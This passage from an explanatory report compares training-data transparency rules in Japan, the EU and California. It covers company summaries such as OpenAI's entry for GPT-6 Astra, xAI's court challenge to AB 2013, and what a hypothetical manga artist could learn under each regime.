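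The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Small developers of open models still get the best grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness. Among the companies whose image generators worry illustrators, Adobe got a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness, while Midjourney got a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't appear to have one, including Sora 2, the video generator at the centre of CODA's dispute with OpenAI.

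Even the summaries that exist may be hard to find. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act training transparency* that there is no official register, and each provider publishes wherever it likes. Japan's secretariat at least keeps a list with links.

### OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how specific the entries are. It is dated 2 September, the day before OpenAI released the model in the EU. OpenAI ticked the largest size for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

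The summary lists one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving its version, and one crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls. The company uses the US government's list of "notorious markets" to decide which pirate sites to exclude. This disclosure is more informative than the Japanese secretariat's sample answer on pirate sites, which doesn't name a list.

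Other entries are much weaker. In the entry for the largest domains it crawled, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but names no domains. The template has yes and no boxes for whether the provider has licensed data from rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote about "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

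The period for the crawled data runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler can't have collected the oldest material. OpenAI doesn't explain the dates, which may refer to data that someone else gathered or to when the pages first appeared. An artist would need to know which in order to check the period against her server logs.

### California's twelve topics

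California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that was released in 2022 or later and is available to Californians, whether free or paid. Like Japan's code, it has no general exception for small companies or open models. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and systems for national security or defence that are available only to a federal body.

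The developer posts documentation on its own website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Several concern where the data came from and when:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- when it first used the datasets.

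The developer also describes the types of data, their approximate quantity, how it cleaned them and how they serve the system's purpose. Finally, it states whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it used synthetic data.

Some of the disclosures that California requires are less useful than they look. Copyright protects nearly everything that people write or draw and put online, so a developer that crawled the web has to answer "yes" when asked whether its training data includes copyrighted material, and readers learn little from the answer. A developer can also describe its sources in general terms, because the law doesn't require a list of websites or crawler names.

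PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's early postings described their training data broadly, without details about particular datasets. These descriptions closely follow the law's words "high-level summary", so they may well be all that it requires.

AB 2013 sets no fine of its own. California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue businesses for unlawful practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue under that law only if they lost money or property because of the violation. An artist would find it hard to show that she lost money because a training data summary was too vague.

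### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to stop the law. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also relies on its constitutional right to free speech, which can include a right not to be forced to speak.

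On 4 March 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in Los Angeles, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

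xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On 22 July, Columbia University's Knight Institute filed a brief in support of transparency. In its summary of the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that laws like this one can break that control. At that stage, supporters of the law expected a decision later in the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

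xAI has published summaries in the EU, and the AI Accountability Lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C on both measures. This makes it harder to believe that any public summary would destroy the company's trade secrets. xAI could reply that the EU's template was designed to protect trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no exception for them. But this difference matters little, because a developer can address most of California's twelve topics in very general terms.

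If xAI wins on free speech grounds, other American states will find it harder to pass similar laws. The ruling wouldn't affect Japan's code, because the code doesn't force anyone to publish anything.

### The three sets of rules side by side

| | Japan's Principles Code | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; follow or explain | Binding | Binding, but under challenge in court |
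| Who is covered | Developers of generative AI, and companies that build it into their own services | Providers of general-purpose models, including open ones | Developers, including those that substantially modify a system |
| Level of detail | Outline of 17 matters; sample answers of a line or two | Fixed form with size ranges and large public datasets by name | High-level summary on twelve topics |
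| Named domains | No | Top 10% of those crawled; for small firms, 5% or 1,000 | No |
| Questions about single works | Companies should answer some questions about web addresses | Commission recommends answering questions about domains | None |
| Trade secrets | A company may withhold them and say why | The form asks for less where secrets are likely | No exception |
| Penalties | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; probably up to $2,500 per violation under another law |

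A company that operates in all three places has to write three different documents about the same model. CCIA, the technology companies' association, asked Japan to recognise disclosures companies have already made elsewhere. This would be sensible for the data and crawler entries, where the EU form covers nearly everything in Japan's outline and more. A company would still have to describe its retrieval data and most of the protective measures.

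### What could one manga artist find out?

Suppose a manga artist in Sendai has posted 120 pages of short comics on her small website since 2022. She suspects that Asagiri, the invented company from earlier examples, trained its image generator Kasumi 2.1 on them. Asagiri offers Kasumi in Japan, the EU and California and follows the rules in all three. The model is large enough for the AI Act to apply.

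She can read the European and Californian documents from Sendai, since both are public. The EU summary lists KasumiBot's name, the period in which it collected pictures, the types of site it visited and a link to the public dataset Minato Captions. It also gives the date of Asagiri's newest training data, which was missing from its Japanese outline. If that date is January 2026, Asagiri can't have trained this version on the comic she posted in March.

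Her website won't be on the list of domains. Asagiri has only twelve employees, so it names at most 1,000 domains. If KasumiBot took pictures from 300,000 domains, even a large company would name only the top 30,000, and a site with 120 pictures would have little chance of being among them. If she had posted on a big manga platform, she might well find the platform on the list, but not her own page, because companies enter only the main part of each domain name on the form.

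The Californian document adds very little, because nothing in it distinguishes her comics from anyone else's. Asagiri would tell her that its data came from public websites and licensed archives and include copyrighted works, and would give the month it first used the data.

She can also write to Asagiri. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on content scraped from a domain that isn't on the list. She needs a legitimate interest, which a copyright owner has, but she doesn't have to be preparing a lawsuit. If KasumiBot ignored her robots.txt file and Asagiri has signed the EU's code of practice, she can complain to Asagiri's copyright contact.

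Under Japan's Principle 2, she could ask about pictures that Asagiri bought from its supplier as well as those it crawled. But she would have to be preparing legal action to ask, so the European recommendation suits her better if she just wants information.

She would learn less from real companies. OpenAI was not on Japan's list in October, so she would start with its EU summary. She could look for GPTBot in her server logs and search Common Crawl for her web address, but a match in either place wouldn't prove that OpenAI trained on her comics. In Japan, Google has already declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. It gave technical reasons that don't depend on the country, so citing the Commission's recommendation probably wouldn't get her a better answer.

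The same answer would also have different legal value in each place. In Japan, crawling her site is usually lawful, but a developer's confirmation that it did so may help her show that a similar picture relied on hers. If EU copyright law applied and she had validly opted out, the same confirmation could be evidence that the copying itself was illegal. In California, US federal copyright law determines whether training needs permission, and a state disclosure law can't change that.

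### Is Japan's code weaker because it is voluntary?

The EU's rules are probably better than Japan's code at getting companies to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Adobe and Midjourney have all published summaries for the EU, and none of them was on Japan's list of 27 October. Some companies that seemed to ignore the EU's rules at first have also published summaries. In August, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's list now includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, but not Alibaba, whose Qwen model ABEJA has built on.

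The comparison is a little unfair to Japan, because its list was one day old. Five months after the EU's duty began, researchers had found only five documents, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the legal duty alone had achieved very little by then. Most of the growth in that number came around the date when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and Japan has no such date scheduled. The timing suggests that the fines mattered, although companies may also have needed time to understand the form.

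The code's voluntary status explains much less about how detailed companies' disclosures are. California's law is binding, but OpenAI and Anthropic responded to it with generalities. In its template, the EU explicitly asks for domain names, but OpenAI described categories instead. A company that posts something vague looks much better than one that posts nothing, and a regulator has to spend time proving that the entry is inadequate. The European Commission has the power to do this, so EU entries may improve.

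Japan's outline would be less informative than the EU's even if every company followed it, because companies don't have to give quantities or a list of domains, and the secretariat's samples encourage one-word answers. The secretariat could add quantities and a domain list to its samples without making either compulsory. A company that left them out would then have to explain why, which would be difficult if it had already prepared the information for the EU.

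More detail about a dataset's contents would not answer every question either. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws like these don't reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such laws to nutrition labels and find that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. An artist who reads that a model was trained on "publicly available images" has no option comparable to a shopper's choice of a cereal with less sugar.

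### Does it go further by allowing questions about single works?

Principles 2 and 3 of Japan's code set out who can ask about training data, what they should send and what counts as a reason for refusing. California has nothing like them, and the EU has only one paragraph of advice, in the notice that accompanies its template. That advice covers only domains that a provider scraped, while Japan's code also covers data from suppliers and public datasets. Users of AI have a way to ask under the code too, and the maker of an app is expected to name the developer of the model inside it.

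But "single works" is an exaggeration. The drafters' typical question is about a website's domain, and so is the question the Commission recommends answering. The Commission's advice is also more favorable to the person asking, since it doesn't limit requests to people preparing legal action or make them promise how they will use the answer.

Neither procedure is enforceable. A company that refuses in Japan should publish its reasons, as Google and ABEJA did, so that outsiders can examine them. A company that ignores the Commission's advice doesn't have to explain anything. Published reasons are an advantage of the Japanese approach, but a modest one for an artist who wanted an answer.

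A rebuttable presumption of use, which Biga mentions, would help her more than either procedure. A court would assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. The developer could clear itself by producing good records, but if it had kept none, it would bear the risk instead of the artist. Biga counts such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development that the EU's opt-out avoids. The objection has some force, because a small developer without records could lose a case over a drawing it had never copied.
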